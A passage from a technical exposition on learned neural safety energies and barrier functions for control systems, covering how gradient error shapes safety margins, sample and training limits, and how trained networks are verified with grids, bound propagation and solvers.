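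The network in their proof interpolates the target on a grid with spacing δ. Its value error shrinks in proportion to δ², but its gradient error only in proportion to δ. For the energy x² on the cart's track, the value error is δ²/4 and the slope error is δ. Reducing the value error to 0.01 therefore takes 20 pieces, while reducing the slope error to 0.02 takes 200. In ten dimensions, making the grid ten times finer in every direction multiplies the number of cells by 10¹⁰.

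Grüne and colleagues study control Lyapunov functions, which are energies that equal zero at an equilibrium, are positive elsewhere, and can always be lowered by some input. Kinks make this last property harder to check, in a way that depends on their shape. At a ridge, the network equals the smaller of two smooth pieces. An input that lowers either piece there also lowers the minimum, so checking the regions on either side is enough.

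At a valley, the network equals the larger of the two pieces that meet there, so the same control input must lower both pieces to lower the energy. For example, suppose a learned energy for the cart has a V-shaped valley at x = 0.5. Moving left lowers the energy on the right side of the valley, and moving right lowers it on the left side, but neither lowers it at the bottom. Random samples almost never land exactly on a kink, so a training procedure has to place extra points there. If the gradient error is small enough, both pieces slope the same way as the target and the valley cannot occur. The problem arises for trained networks whose gradient error is unknown.

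To avoid valleys, Grüne and colleagues build the energy as the minimum of several smooth subnetworks. (In one place they call the resulting kinks convex, but a minimum of smooth functions has concave kinks.) In their example, the state can move only along circles through the origin, and the controller chooses the direction. The controller must switch between clockwise and anticlockwise somewhere on each circle, so no smooth control Lyapunov function exists. They trained two subnetworks of 32 sigmoid units each on the two halves of a known solution and joined them with rectifiers. Because training used the formula for this solution, the example shows that a network can represent such a function, but not how to find an unknown one.

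### Training on gradients as well as values

If the gradient of E* is available, a developer can include it in the training loss. *Sobolev training* does this, and is named after the Sobolev norms, which measure a function together with its derivatives. For a sampled state x, the loss is

(E_θ(x) − E*(x))² + λ·|∇E_θ(x) − ∇E*(x)|²

where λ sets the weight of the gradients. The ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) adds only 0.00005 to the average of the first term, but it adds 50λ to the average of the second.

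Training on derivatives also gets more information from each sample, which in ten dimensions supplies one value and ten slopes. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) reports better results on new data, particularly when training data are scarce. To save computation, it also proposes comparing derivatives along random directions instead of computing all of them. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) cites later engineering applications to airfoil design and models of materials.

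*Sobolev Training for Implicit Neural Representations with Approximated Image Derivatives* (2022) notes that rectifier networks converge relatively poorly when trained in this way, although in theory they can match both values and first derivatives. It also notes that networks with periodic activations fit derivatives robustly. The rectifier networks' poor convergence is likely due in part to their slope being constant between kinks. Moving a kink slightly does not change the slope at a sampled state unless the kink crosses that state, so the gradient term provides almost no information about where the kinks should go.

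*Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, under idealised conditions, a sufficiently wide two-layer rectifier network can be trained to fit any given values and directional derivatives at the training points if those points are far enough apart. The result does not bound the gradient error between those points.

Training on values alone can also recover derivatives in the limit. *On learning the derivatives of an unknown mapping with multilayer feedforward networks* proves that least-squares estimates and their derivatives converge to the target and its derivatives as the numbers of hidden units and training examples grow. This result does not bound the gradient error of a particular network trained on a particular data set.

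Matching gradients does not keep the parameters small either. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) reports experiments with targets that no network of the given size can represent exactly. The parameters grew as the error fell. They grew slowly compared with the fall in error, but according to the paper, other targets may require much faster growth.

All these methods need the target's gradient or enough data to estimate it. A designer can differentiate a hand-written safety index, but labels of safe and unsafe text don't include the gradient.

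### The error budget of a barrier condition

In its simplest form, the barrier condition for b = c − E requires that, at every state,

∇b·F + αb ≥ 0

where F is the closed-loop velocity, meaning the velocity with the controller in place, and α is a positive constant. The barrier may therefore fall at a rate of at most αb.

Suppose that the controller uses the learned barrier b_θ = c − E_θ, while safety depends on the ideal barrier b* = c − E*. Write ε₀ for the supremum error of the values and ε₁ for the gradient error, and let M be an upper limit on the speed |F|. The true condition equals the learned one plus two error terms:

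∇b*·F + αb* = (∇b_θ·F + αb_θ) + (∇b* − ∇b_θ)·F + α(b* − b_θ)

The second term on the right is at least −Mε₁ and the third is at least −αε₀. The true condition therefore holds if the controller enforces the learned one with some slack:

∇b_θ·F + αb_θ ≥ Mε₁ + αε₀

With M = 5, α = 1, ε₀ = 0.01 and ε₁ = 0.02, the required slack is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. The gradient error contributes ten times as much as the value error. For the ripple, which has a gradient error of 10, the gradient term alone would be 50. Grüne and colleagues use the same product of speed limit and gradient error in their proof for Lyapunov functions.

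Some input must also meet the stricter learned condition. The learned and true conditions can differ by up to 0.11 in either direction, so such an input exists if some input meets the true condition with a slack of 0.22. For the cart with b* = 1 − x² and a motor that sets its speed directly, the left side of the true condition at x = 1 is twice the inward speed, so moving inwards at 11 centimetres per second is enough.

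This is pessimistic because M is the cart's top speed. If the controller replaces M with the speed of the input it is considering, an inward speed of about 1 centimetre per second is enough.

If the controller enforces the learned condition without any slack, the error bound still limits the damage. The true barrier then satisfies

∇b*·F + αb* ≥ −(Mε₁ + αε₀)

so b* never falls below −(Mε₁/α + ε₀), provided that the error bounds and the learned condition hold on the slightly larger set. In the example, the true energy can reach 1.11 and the cart can overshoot by about 5 centimetres. Lowering the threshold by 0.11 in advance would compensate for this. A larger α also reduces the overshoot, but it lets the system approach the edge faster.

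The budget is needed only when the safety argument starts from E*. If the designer verifies that b_θ itself meets the barrier condition for the true velocity at every state, the set where b_θ ≥ 0 is forward invariant, whatever the gradient error. The designer must still show that this set contains no unsafe states, but a bound on the values is enough to show that.

### Why a Lyapunov function has no slack at the equilibrium

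A Lyapunov function V is an energy that falls along every trajectory towards an equilibrium, a state at which the system can rest. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. The velocity is zero at the equilibrium, so V cannot fall there. In a continuous system, the rate at which V falls shrinks to zero as the state approaches the equilibrium, so any fixed approximation error eventually exceeds it.

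Suppose the cart moves with velocity −x, so that it approaches the centre, and let V = x². V then falls at the rate 2x². Suppose the learned function is V_θ = (x − 0.01)², whose slope is wrong by 0.02 everywhere. Its minimum is at 0.01 metres instead of zero, so V_θ rises from 0 to 0.0001 as the cart moves from there to the centre. Outside this 1-centimetre strip, except at the exact centre, V_θ falls as it should.

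For this reason, Grüne and colleagues do not require the inequalities to hold in a small ball around the equilibrium. They call a function that meets this weaker requirement a practical control Lyapunov function. They prove that rectifier networks can represent one for a ball of any radius r > 0 if, outside the ball, the system has a suitable control Lyapunov function that is the minimum of finitely many smooth functions. They know of no theorem that guarantees such a finite minimum, although every example they found in the literature appears to have one.

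A controller based on such a function brings the state near the equilibrium but not necessarily to it. The state can end up anywhere in the smallest region V ≤ constant that contains the ball. For example, if the ball has radius r and V lies between |x|² and 4|x|², that region can extend to a distance of 2r, because a state at distance r can have energy up to 4r². A more accurate network allows a smaller ball, but for any fixed error this argument leaves a ball of positive radius. To prove convergence to the equilibrium, the designer needs a separate argument inside the ball, such as an analysis of the linearised system.

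Barrier functions usually avoid this problem because they need slack at the edge of the safe set, where the system can still be moving inwards. If the closed-loop system has an equilibrium on that edge, however, both F and b are zero there, and the condition holds with no slack. The designer then has to choose a smaller safe set or a controller that does not bring the system to rest on the edge.

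## Whether gradient training finds the approximating parameters

The margins in the last two sections depend on a known bound on the trained network's error. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network meets such a bound, but gradient training does not search for that network directly. Whether training ends near parameters that meet the bound depends on the loss, the training examples and the random initial parameters.

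### Three parts of the error

Fix an architecture. Let E_A be a network of that architecture with the smallest possible supremum error, E_S a network that fits the training data as well as the architecture allows, and E_θ the network that training returns. (If no network attains the minimum, one that comes very close will do.) At every state,

|E_θ − E*| ≤ |E_θ − E_S| + |E_S − E_A| + |E_A − E*|

The approximation error |E_A − E*| depends only on the architecture and the target, and it is the only one of the three errors that the theorem bounds. The sampling error |E_S − E_A| arises because the data cover only some of the states. The optimisation error |E_θ − E_S| arises because training may not find the best fit.

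Two rectifier units can represent |x| exactly on the cart's track, so the approximation error is zero. But if every training position lies to the right of the centre, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, also fits the data perfectly. At x = −2 this network returns −2 instead of 2, so the sampling error there is 4.

Now suppose that the data cover the whole track evenly, but the two units start as max(0, x − 3) and max(0, −x − 3). Both are zero everywhere on the track, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to their weights. Training can adjust only the constant a₀, which under a squared loss settles at 1, the average of |x|. The network gives every position an energy of 1, so the optimisation error at the centre is 1.

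Theoretical work often leaves out whether training finds the approximating parameters. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) describes the usual split into approximation and generalisation error, which assumes that the trained network is the best fit to the data.

### Losses that contain no target energy

Didier and colleagues could compute E* with a solver, so their loss measured the gap between E_θ and E* at each sampled state. A developer who has only labels needs a loss that does not contain E*. A common choice is the logistic loss, which is ln(1 + e^(E_θ − c)) for a safe example and ln(1 + e^(c − E_θ)) for an unsafe one.

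As a result, the loss can fall while the supremum error rises. For example, with training positions at 0.8 metres (safe) and 1.2 metres (unsafe), the ideal energy |x| has a loss of about 0.6 at both. The much steeper function 1 + 100(|x| − 1) has a loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, although it differs from |x| by up to 99 on the track. It still classifies every position correctly, but its scale depends on how long training ran, and an error bound or margin stated on the scale of |x| does not apply to it.

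When the same state is sometimes labeled safe and sometimes unsafe, the expected loss is lowest at an energy of c + ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of unsafe labels at that state. Doubling the number of unsafe examples then raises this energy by ln 2, or about 0.69, at every such state. The target therefore depends partly on the developer's mix of safe and unsafe examples.

Contrastive losses compare examples in pairs, for instance through ln(1 + e^(E_θ(safe) − E_θ(unsafe))). Only the difference in energy matters, so adding a constant to every energy leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss does not fix a threshold between safe and unsafe. If each pair consists of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, there may be no single threshold that works across prompts. For example, the safe and unsafe answers might have energies 0 and 2 for one prompt, and 5 and 7 for another. Both pairs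 are ordered correctly, but the safe answer to the second prompt has a higher energy than the unsafe answer to the first.

If the logistic losses of all training examples add up to less than ln 2, every training example is on the correct side of the threshold. For 10,000 examples, this requires an average loss below 0.00007. The developer still has to check how the function classifies inputs between the training examples.

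### What the data leave undetermined

Suppose the cart's rail has a loose joint at 0.5 metres, which makes a strip 4 millimetres wide unsafe. The true energy is then |x| plus a spike of height 1 in that strip. If a developer samples 1,000 positions at random, the probability that none falls in the strip is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the data are the same as they would be for a rail without the loose joint.

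Both targets then give the same loss, and so the same gradients, for every θ. Training from the same starting point with the same random choices therefore returns the same network for both. The targets differ by 1 at the top of the spike, so that network is wrong there by at least 0.5 for one of them. The universal approximation theorem holds for each target, but the data do not determine which one to approximate.

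Common remedies do not help here. A penalty on large weights depends only on θ, so it is the same for both targets. Sobolev training adds the target's slopes to the data, but the spike has zero slope outside the strip. Choosing each new sample based on earlier answers does not help either, because identical answers lead to the same next position.

In high dimensions, large unsampled regions are unavoidable. If each of N samples in the d-dimensional unit cube is surrounded by a smaller cube of half-width r, the smaller cubes together cover a volume of at most N(2r)^d. Grohs and colleagues set r to N^(−1/d)/4, which makes this bound 2^(−d). In ten dimensions, more than 99.9% of the unit cube then lies outside the smaller cubes, and every point there differs from each sample by more than r in at least one coordinate. With a million samples, this r is about 0.06.

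The steeper the target may be, the higher a hidden bump can be. With Lipschitz constant 4, a bump of half-width r can be 4r high. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the samples must therefore leave no gap of half-width above 0.0125. In ten dimensions this takes at least about 10¹⁶ samples, the number of cells in the earlier interpolation grid. In two dimensions a few thousand samples are enough if the method turns them into a function whose steepness is also bounded.

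### Sample counts for targets that small networks represent

Even when a small network represents the target exactly, its few parameters don't guarantee that a few samples are enough to determine it, as n samples are for a one-variable polynomial with n coefficients. This is because a small rectifier network can contain a bump. Three rectifier units per coordinate form a tent of height 1, and one further unit can add the d tents, subtract d − 1 and cut off negative values. The result is positive only in a small region around one point, where every tent is near its top.

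*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves an explicit lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn a target function. The possible targets include all ReLU networks with d inputs, L ≥ 3 layers of width up to 3d, and weights within a fixed limit. Guaranteeing a supremum error of ε for every target requires a number of samples proportional to ε^(−d), even if the samples are noiseless and the learner can choose them adaptively, use randomness and compute without limit.

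If no weight exceeds c in size and ε = 1/1024, the bound is

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, that is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, but a network of this shape has about 11,000 parameters.

This number is so large partly because networks with weights of up to 2 can produce outputs of about 10¹³, which makes an error of 1/1024 a very strict requirement. Berner and colleagues also consider tighter limits on the weights. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most 4, their bound for the same d, L and ε falls to about 7 × 10¹⁵. At ε = 0.05 it falls below one sample and so rules nothing out. They note that under strong regularisation the exponential growth becomes visible only for very small errors.

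Assigning each small cell the value at a nearby sample gives a matching upper bound of order ε^(−d). The constants in the two bounds differ, so the exact number of samples needed remains open.

The guarantees are much better for average error. Berner and colleagues cite standard results showing that the number of samples needed to reach a given mean squared error grows only polynomially with d. These results assume that the learner finds the best fit to the data, which may be infeasible.

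The difference between average and worst-case error also appears in ordinary training. In one of their examples, a network trained on 1,000 samples of an oscillating function had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19. In a larger experiment of 8,640 training runs, they trained "student" networks on samples from randomly generated "teacher" networks with one or three inputs. The worst-case errors were clearly larger than the average ones, and with one input the worst-case errors hardly improved as the number of samples increased from 100 to 100,000. In the case they plotted, the large error came from spikes in the teacher network's output between the samples.

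*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) considers all functions that networks with n non-zero weights can approximate to within n^(−α). A large α means that small networks can approximate these functions very well. If the networks may have three or more layers, no method based on N samples can guarantee a supremum error that falls faster than about N^(−1/d), however large α is. If depth is unlimited, no method can guarantee a power-law rate in N, however slow. Limiting the size of the weights, including through the usual form of weight decay, does not remove this gap between how well networks can approximate the functions and how well any method can learn them from samples.

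For example, when d = 10 and α = 2, reducing the supremum error by a factor of 10 takes about 3 times as many weights but about 10¹⁰ times as many samples. Classical polynomial approximation has no such gap, because the error can fall as fast with the number of samples as with the number of coefficients.

For the root mean square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender's upper limit on the rate was N^(−3/2), which left room for rapid learning. Grohs and colleagues lowered it in 2025 to N^(−(1/2 + 1/d)). Under the new limit, guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error takes at least 46 times as many samples in ten dimensions, up from 5 times, and at least 91 times as many in a hundred dimensions. Simple random averaging needs 100 times as many, so in high dimensions no learning method can guarantee much better for the whole class. Grohs and colleagues do not know whether their limit is the best possible. They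 also prove that for inputs that are themselves functions, such as the initial temperature along a rod, no power of N gives a guaranteed rate for the supremum error.

These bounds all concern the worst target in a class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical targets are as hard, and knowledge about the target can completely change how hard it is. But a safety argument that rests on universal approximation alone assumes only that some network is close to E*, so the lower bounds still apply in full.

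### The difficulty of finding the best fit

Even when the data determine the target, training still has to minimise the loss. Blum and Rivest (1992), cited by Berner and colleagues, showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can classify a given set of examples correctly. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows polynomially with its size, and most researchers expect that none exists.

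Training can be harder still when the parameters are real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ, even for two-layer networks with linear activations. Their proof relies on unusual patterns of connections, and its instances would be easy if the networks were fully connected. They conjectured that the result also holds for fully connected networks, and *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) proved it for those with two layers, rectifier activations, two inputs and two outputs.

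Hardness results of this kind may not apply here, because they concern finding the best fit to specially constructed data sets with a network of fixed, usually small size. With enough units, a network can be made to fit the data easily without gradient descent. For a random direction w, the numbers w·x differ for all n training states, so the one-dimensional formula from the proof of the theorem gives a network of at most n rectifier units that passes through every data point. However, this network's energy never changes when the state moves at right angles to w, so low training loss does not guarantee a good approximation away from the data.

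### Targets that leave almost no trace in the gradient

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies a more specific obstacle to gradient training. A machine with d switches, some of which are wired to its power supply, illustrates the obstacle. Flipping a wired switch turns the power on or off, so the machine is live exactly when an odd number of the wired switches are up. Each state is labeled +1 or −1 according to this parity, and the learner does not know which switches are wired.

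A network with 10d rectifier units is more than large enough to represent any such parity over d switches. But training became harder as d increased, and at around 30 switches the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

Their explanation concerns how much the gradient depends on the target h. For a squared loss, the only part of the gradient that involves h is the average of h(x) times the derivative of the network's output with respect to its parameters. This measures the correlation between the derivative and the target. There are 2^d possible parities, and no two of them are correlated. The squared correlations of any fixed function with all of them therefore add up to at most its mean square, which we can call G². For a parity chosen at random, the expected squared size of the informative part of the gradient is at most

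G² / 2^d

For 30 switches, that part is typically about 1/33,000 of G. If training estimates the gradient from B random states, the noise is around G/√B, so B would have to be about a billion for that part to be as large as the noise. For 50 switches, that part is 1/33 million of G, which is less than the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for any architecture, so a larger network does not help unless its G is also enormous.

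In this example, neither approximation nor sampling is the obstacle. Each state gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which switches are wired. With 30 switches, 40 random states determine the wiring with about 99.9% probability, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report a similar bound for periodic functions of a weighted sum of continuous inputs, when the weights are large and the inputs follow a smooth distribution. *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (2023) extends the argument to a cryptography problem whose possible targets are only approximately uncorrelated.

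The proof that a weak signal makes learning fail assumes that the learner receives each gradient with a tiny error that may take any form. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) objects that such a proof does not show that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, fails on parities. It notes that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients at random inputs, and suggests that a carefully designed starting point might let gradient descent do so. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) repeats the objection. The experiment and the bound are therefore strong evidence that ordinary training from ordinary starting points fails on parities, but they do not prove that every use of gradients would.

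Physical hazards rarely depend on a parity of thirty switches, but another experiment in the same paper has a more general lesson. Each input was a set of k small images of a line, and the label was whether the number of lines sloping a certain way was odd or even. A network trained only on this label learned much more slowly than one also trained on the slope of each line. For larger k, it made no visible progress in the 20,000 training steps plotted, compared with 2,500 plotted for the network with the extra labels. A developer who can label the parts of a safety function, such as the danger from each obstacle, may therefore avoid a difficulty that adding units would not fix.

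### Accurate networks that no algorithm computes

A different barrier applies to every training algorithm, whether or not it uses gradients. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) consider well-conditioned problems in scientific computing where universal approximation guarantees that stable and accurate networks exist. They prove that for any number of digits K > 2 there are cases where no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network correct to K digits with probability above 1/2. In the same cases, algorithms can compute a network correct to K − 1 digits, but only with arbitrarily large amounts of training data. For K − 2 digits, a limited data set is enough.

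An algorithm receives real numbers only to finite precision, which can prevent it from finding a solution that exists. Suppose we want non-negative numbers u and v with the smallest possible sum such that u + a·v = 1. The answer is u = 1 and v = 0 if a is slightly less than 1, but u = 0 and v = 1/a if a is slightly more than 1. An algorithm that can read a to any chosen number of digits, but never exactly, may be unable to tell which case applies.

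The barrier shows that an accurate network can exist even when no training procedure can compute it. This result concerns specially constructed families of problems and depends on the accuracy required, so a designer who needs two correct digits for a particular energy function may still be able to get them.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, training a rectifier network of a fixed architecture gives a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems. The result assumes that the architecture is fixed in advance, so it does not rule out methods that choose the architecture to suit the problem.

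### What very wide networks achieve

There are also positive theorems about gradient descent. Let r_i = E_θ(x_i) − E*(x_i) be the error at training state x_i, and let g_i be the gradient of E_θ(x_i) with respect to the parameters. If training lowers half the sum of the squared errors in very small steps, the errors change at the rate

dr_i/dt = −(K_i1·r_1 + K_i2·r_2 + … + K_in·r_n), where K_ij = g_i·g_j

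The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel of the training data. It generally changes during training, but in a very wide network with a suitable random initialization, each parameter has to move only slightly to fit the data, so K stays almost constant. If its smallest eigenvalue is λ > 0, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt), and the training loss goes to zero.

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018) gives a well-known theorem of this type for networks with one hidden layer of rectifier units. The proof requires a width of order n⁶/λ⁴ for n training examples, and n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ for a thousand examples. Later papers reduced the required width considerably. These theorems explain why the worst-case hardness of training rarely prevents practitioners from reaching a low loss, since practical networks often have far more parameters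 than the data require.

The theorems bound the optimisation error only at the training states, so they do not rule out a bump between those states. They are consistent with the result on parities, because a wide enough network can fit the labels of any finite sample of switch settings and still do no better than chance on new ones.

For simple cases, a few results cover both approximation and optimisation. *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d* (2022) considers networks of limited width, one-dimensional states and, in effect, unlimited data. It proves that gradient descent reaches a definite approximation rate, though it is slower than the best possible rate. A safety function for a robot or a language model, however, has many more dimensions and a finite data set.

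### Sharp features come late

The neural tangent kernel K also indicates the order in which a wide network learns. An error pattern that is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt). Patterns that vary more rapidly tend to have smaller eigenvalues, so the network learns them more slowly, which is known as spectral bias. For rectifier networks with states spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvalue of a wave with k oscillations falls roughly as 1/k² when k is large, so a feature ten times finer takes about a hundred times as long to learn.

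In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman and colleagues (2019) trained networks on sums of sine waves. The networks fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high frequencies had larger amplitudes.

This can mislead a developer who stops training when the loss levels off. Suppose that an energy consists of a broad wave of amplitude 1 and a fine wave of amplitude 0.1, and that their errors shrink exponentially at rates of 1 and 0.01. At t = 5, the error in the broad wave is less than 1% of its amplitude, but the error in the fine wave is still 95% of its amplitude. The mean squared error has fallen from about 0.5 to about 0.005 and is now falling very slowly, although the network has learned almost nothing about the fine wave. A narrow hazard or a sharp edge of the safe set consists largely of such fine components. Here the data and the network's capacity are sufficient,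 so the remaining error is optimisation error.

The same tendency partly explains why trained networks often do well on new data. When the data show a smooth trend, a network that learns broad patterns first is unlikely to put a narrow dip between two examples. But this is not guaranteed, and experiments have found exceptions.

### The accuracy that training reaches in experiments

In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) compared trained networks with what approximation theory permits. They trained fully connected rectifier networks of many sizes on known functions, usually with up to about a thousand random samples and 20 separate data sets. For comparison, they used compressed sensing, a method that fits the samples with a sum of relatively few polynomials.

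On a very smooth function of eight variables, the networks never got more than three digits correct, while compressed sensing got nearly eight. Theory shows that networks can match compressed sensing on this function. The best networks had between a thousand and a hundred thousand parameters, and the largest ones did worse.

Three digits of accuracy can also be seen as a good result. A thousand samples in eight dimensions amount to fewer than three per coordinate, too few for any method to guarantee this accuracy for every function with a moderate Lipschitz constant. The function was much easier to approximate than the worst case, and training took some advantage of this. On a less smooth function of eight variables, the best networks had about one-fifth the error of compressed sensing.

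Step functions are closer to safety labels. Adcock and Dexter trained networks to approximate a function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, in one, two and four dimensions. The networks never achieved more than two correct digits. In theory, a network with only five non-zero weights can achieve a root mean square error of √δ, for any δ > 0, if one weight may be as large as 1/δ. For this network, an error of 0.001 requires a weight of a million. In the experiments, the parameters started near zero and the step size shrank during training, and the weights never grew nearly large enough. Adcock and Dexter suggest that such a training procedure may never reach the accurate solutions.

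They also found networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but were wrong between the training points. One network with 20 hidden layers of 200 units reached a training loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on noiseless data but had a spike near x = 0.2334. A version with 800 units per layer had several such artefacts. If a spike like this points downwards in a safety energy function, a planner can exploit it.

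The experiments cover only one type of network and mainly one loss, and Adcock and Dexter expect some other choices to do better. They measured average error, so the error at some inputs may have been larger than the reported figures. They also used the true function, which a user would not know, to set the tolerance for compressed sensing, and this favoured the polynomial method.

Adcock and Dexter then proved that, for very smooth functions, some architecture and training procedure has the same guaranteed accuracy as compressed sensing with the same number of samples. The hidden layers of such a network reproduce a fixed set of polynomials, and training chooses only how to combine them. Training is therefore a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one, so standard solvers can find the best fit. Because the hidden layers are fixed, the network performs as badly as the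 polynomials do on functions they approximate poorly, such as one that jumps at the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

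## Obtaining a guarantee for the network that was trained

A safety argument does not need the trained network to be close to one particular E*. It needs the network itself to meet the safety conditions. For a learned energy E_θ with threshold c and barrier b_θ = c − E_θ, there are two:

1. Every unsafe state in K has E_θ(x) > c.
2. At every state with E_θ(x) ≤ c, some permitted input keeps b_θ from falling faster than the barrier condition allows.

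Neither condition involves E*. The steep function 1 + 100(|x| − 1), for example, is a poor approximation of |x|, but with threshold 1 it has the same safe set. A network that returns 2 everywhere also passes both conditions, because it accepts no states. The designer therefore also has to list the states that the system must accept.

If some E* meets these conditions with some margin, networks close enough to it in value and gradient also meet them, so universal approximation shows that a suitable network exists. Verification proves the conditions for one trained network, while a constraint built into the network makes a property hold for every θ.

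### A grid and a limit on steepness

The simplest proof checks finitely many states and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the rest. Write the condition as q(x) ≥ 0 and suppose that q has Lipschitz constant 4. If every state lies within 0.01 of some grid point x_i, then

q(x) ≥ q(x_i) − 4 × 0.01

so if q is at least 0.04 at every grid point, it is non-negative everywhere. On the unit square this takes about 5,000 grid points. In ten dimensions it takes about 10²².

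A grid point covers a larger region where the slack q is larger. Where q = 0.4, one point covers a ball of radius 0.1, which in ten dimensions has 10¹⁰ times the volume of a ball of radius 0.01. A verifier can save a lot of computation by refining the grid only where q is small. But q is usually smallest near the edge of the safe set, which has nine dimensions when the state has ten, so refining the grid there still takes many points.

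The designer also needs a Lipschitz constant for the network. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid one, but it is often far too large. In the two-unit network that computes |x|, both layers have norm √2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. In ten dimensions, overestimating the constant by a factor of 2 multiplies the number of grid points by about 1,000.

For the barrier condition, q contains the gradient of the energy. The gradient of a rectifier network jumps at every kink, so q has no Lipschitz constant. The designer has to either use a smooth activation or compare energies at successive time steps as Didier and Zeilinger do.

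### Bounds for whole boxes of states

Bound propagation needs no global Lipschitz constant, because it computes a range of outputs for a whole box of states at once. Suppose the network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) accepts a position when its output is at most 1, and we want to prove that it accepts every position from −1 to 1. Each unit returns a value between 0 and 1 on that box, so interval analysis can only bound the sum by 2, and the proof fails even though the true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because interval analysis treats the two units as independent, when both depend on the same x and can't both be positive.

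Splitting the box at 0 fixes this. The second unit is always zero on [0, 1] and the first is always zero on [−1, 0], so the bound is 1 on each half. Branch and bound repeats this step, discarding every box on which the proof succeeds and splitting the others, until no box remains or it finds a state that violates the property.

A tighter method carries straight-line bounds through the network instead of plain numbers. If the input z of a rectifier lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

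max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On [−1, 1] this gives (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Their sum is 1, so the proof succeeds without a split.

Straight-line bounds are exact on any box where each unit is always on or always off, which makes narrow errors easy to isolate. In the earlier example, the claim is that the network rejects every position from 1.2 to 2 metres, but there is a dip 4 millimetres wide at 1.5 metres. After the first split, the half from 1.6 to 2 metres contains no kink, so the verifier proves the claim there immediately. It keeps halving the part that contains the dip, and after ten halvings the boxes are less than a millimetre wide. Testing their midpoints then finds an accepted position inside the dip.

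When such a method stops early, it can still prove a property, but a failed proof does not show whether the property holds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains this limitation of approximate methods.

### Exact checks with a solver

An exact method considers both cases of every rectifier. Let y be the unit's output and let a be 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. The constraints

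y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = z when a = 1. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints with some whole-number variables, then searches for a state that violates the safety condition. If no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the region, apart from rounding.

The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 300 undecided units has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, although a good solver rules out most of them in large groups. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that the exact problem is typically NP-complete, and that the available tools work surprisingly well on it but large networks remain a problem. Min and Azizan (2024) likewise write in *HardNet* that exact verifiers have not scaled to practical networks. For learned dynamics, Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026) observe in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based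 Neural Networks* that grids and solvers both scale poorly with the state dimension and the network size.

Checking the barrier condition takes more work than checking labels. Within one on-off pattern, the gradient of a rectifier network is a constant vector g, and the energy changes at the rate g·F(x), where F is the velocity. If F is linear in x, this is another linear constraint. If F contains sines or products, the verifier has to bound those too. It must also check the kinks between patterns. The resulting proof holds only where the formula for F is accurate, so a proof that assumes dry-track braking does not apply to a wet track.

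### Training on counterexamples

A failed check can reveal a state where the network is wrong. In counterexample-guided training, the developer trains the network, runs the verifier, adds the violating states to the training data and trains again. If the verifier eventually finds no violation, the last network is proved to meet the conditions the verifier checks, however it was trained. George and colleagues refined their neural controller in a loop like this.

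The loop must end under favourable assumptions. Suppose that every candidate network has a q with Lipschitz constant at most 4, and that training always achieves q ≥ 0.04 at all earlier counterexamples. Then q is non-negative within 0.01 of each of those counterexamples, so every new one lies more than 0.01 from all the old ones. The unit square can hold at most about 12,000 such points. The ten-dimensional unit cube can hold more than 10²⁰, so the limit is not useful there, though a real loop may stop much sooner.

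Training may also fail to fit the counterexamples, or it may correct one violation and create another elsewhere. Using a larger network removes one possible cause, that no network of the given size meets the conditions, but it does not guarantee that training will find a network that does.

The verifier checks only the conditions that the designer wrote down. If the description of the unsafe set omits the loose joint in the cart's rail, the loop can end with a correct proof for a network that treats the joint as safe.

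### Barriers learned from demonstrations

Sometimes engineers know the dynamics but cannot write down the unsafe set, and have only recordings of an expert who kept the system safe. The covering argument then requires the recorded data to be dense enough.

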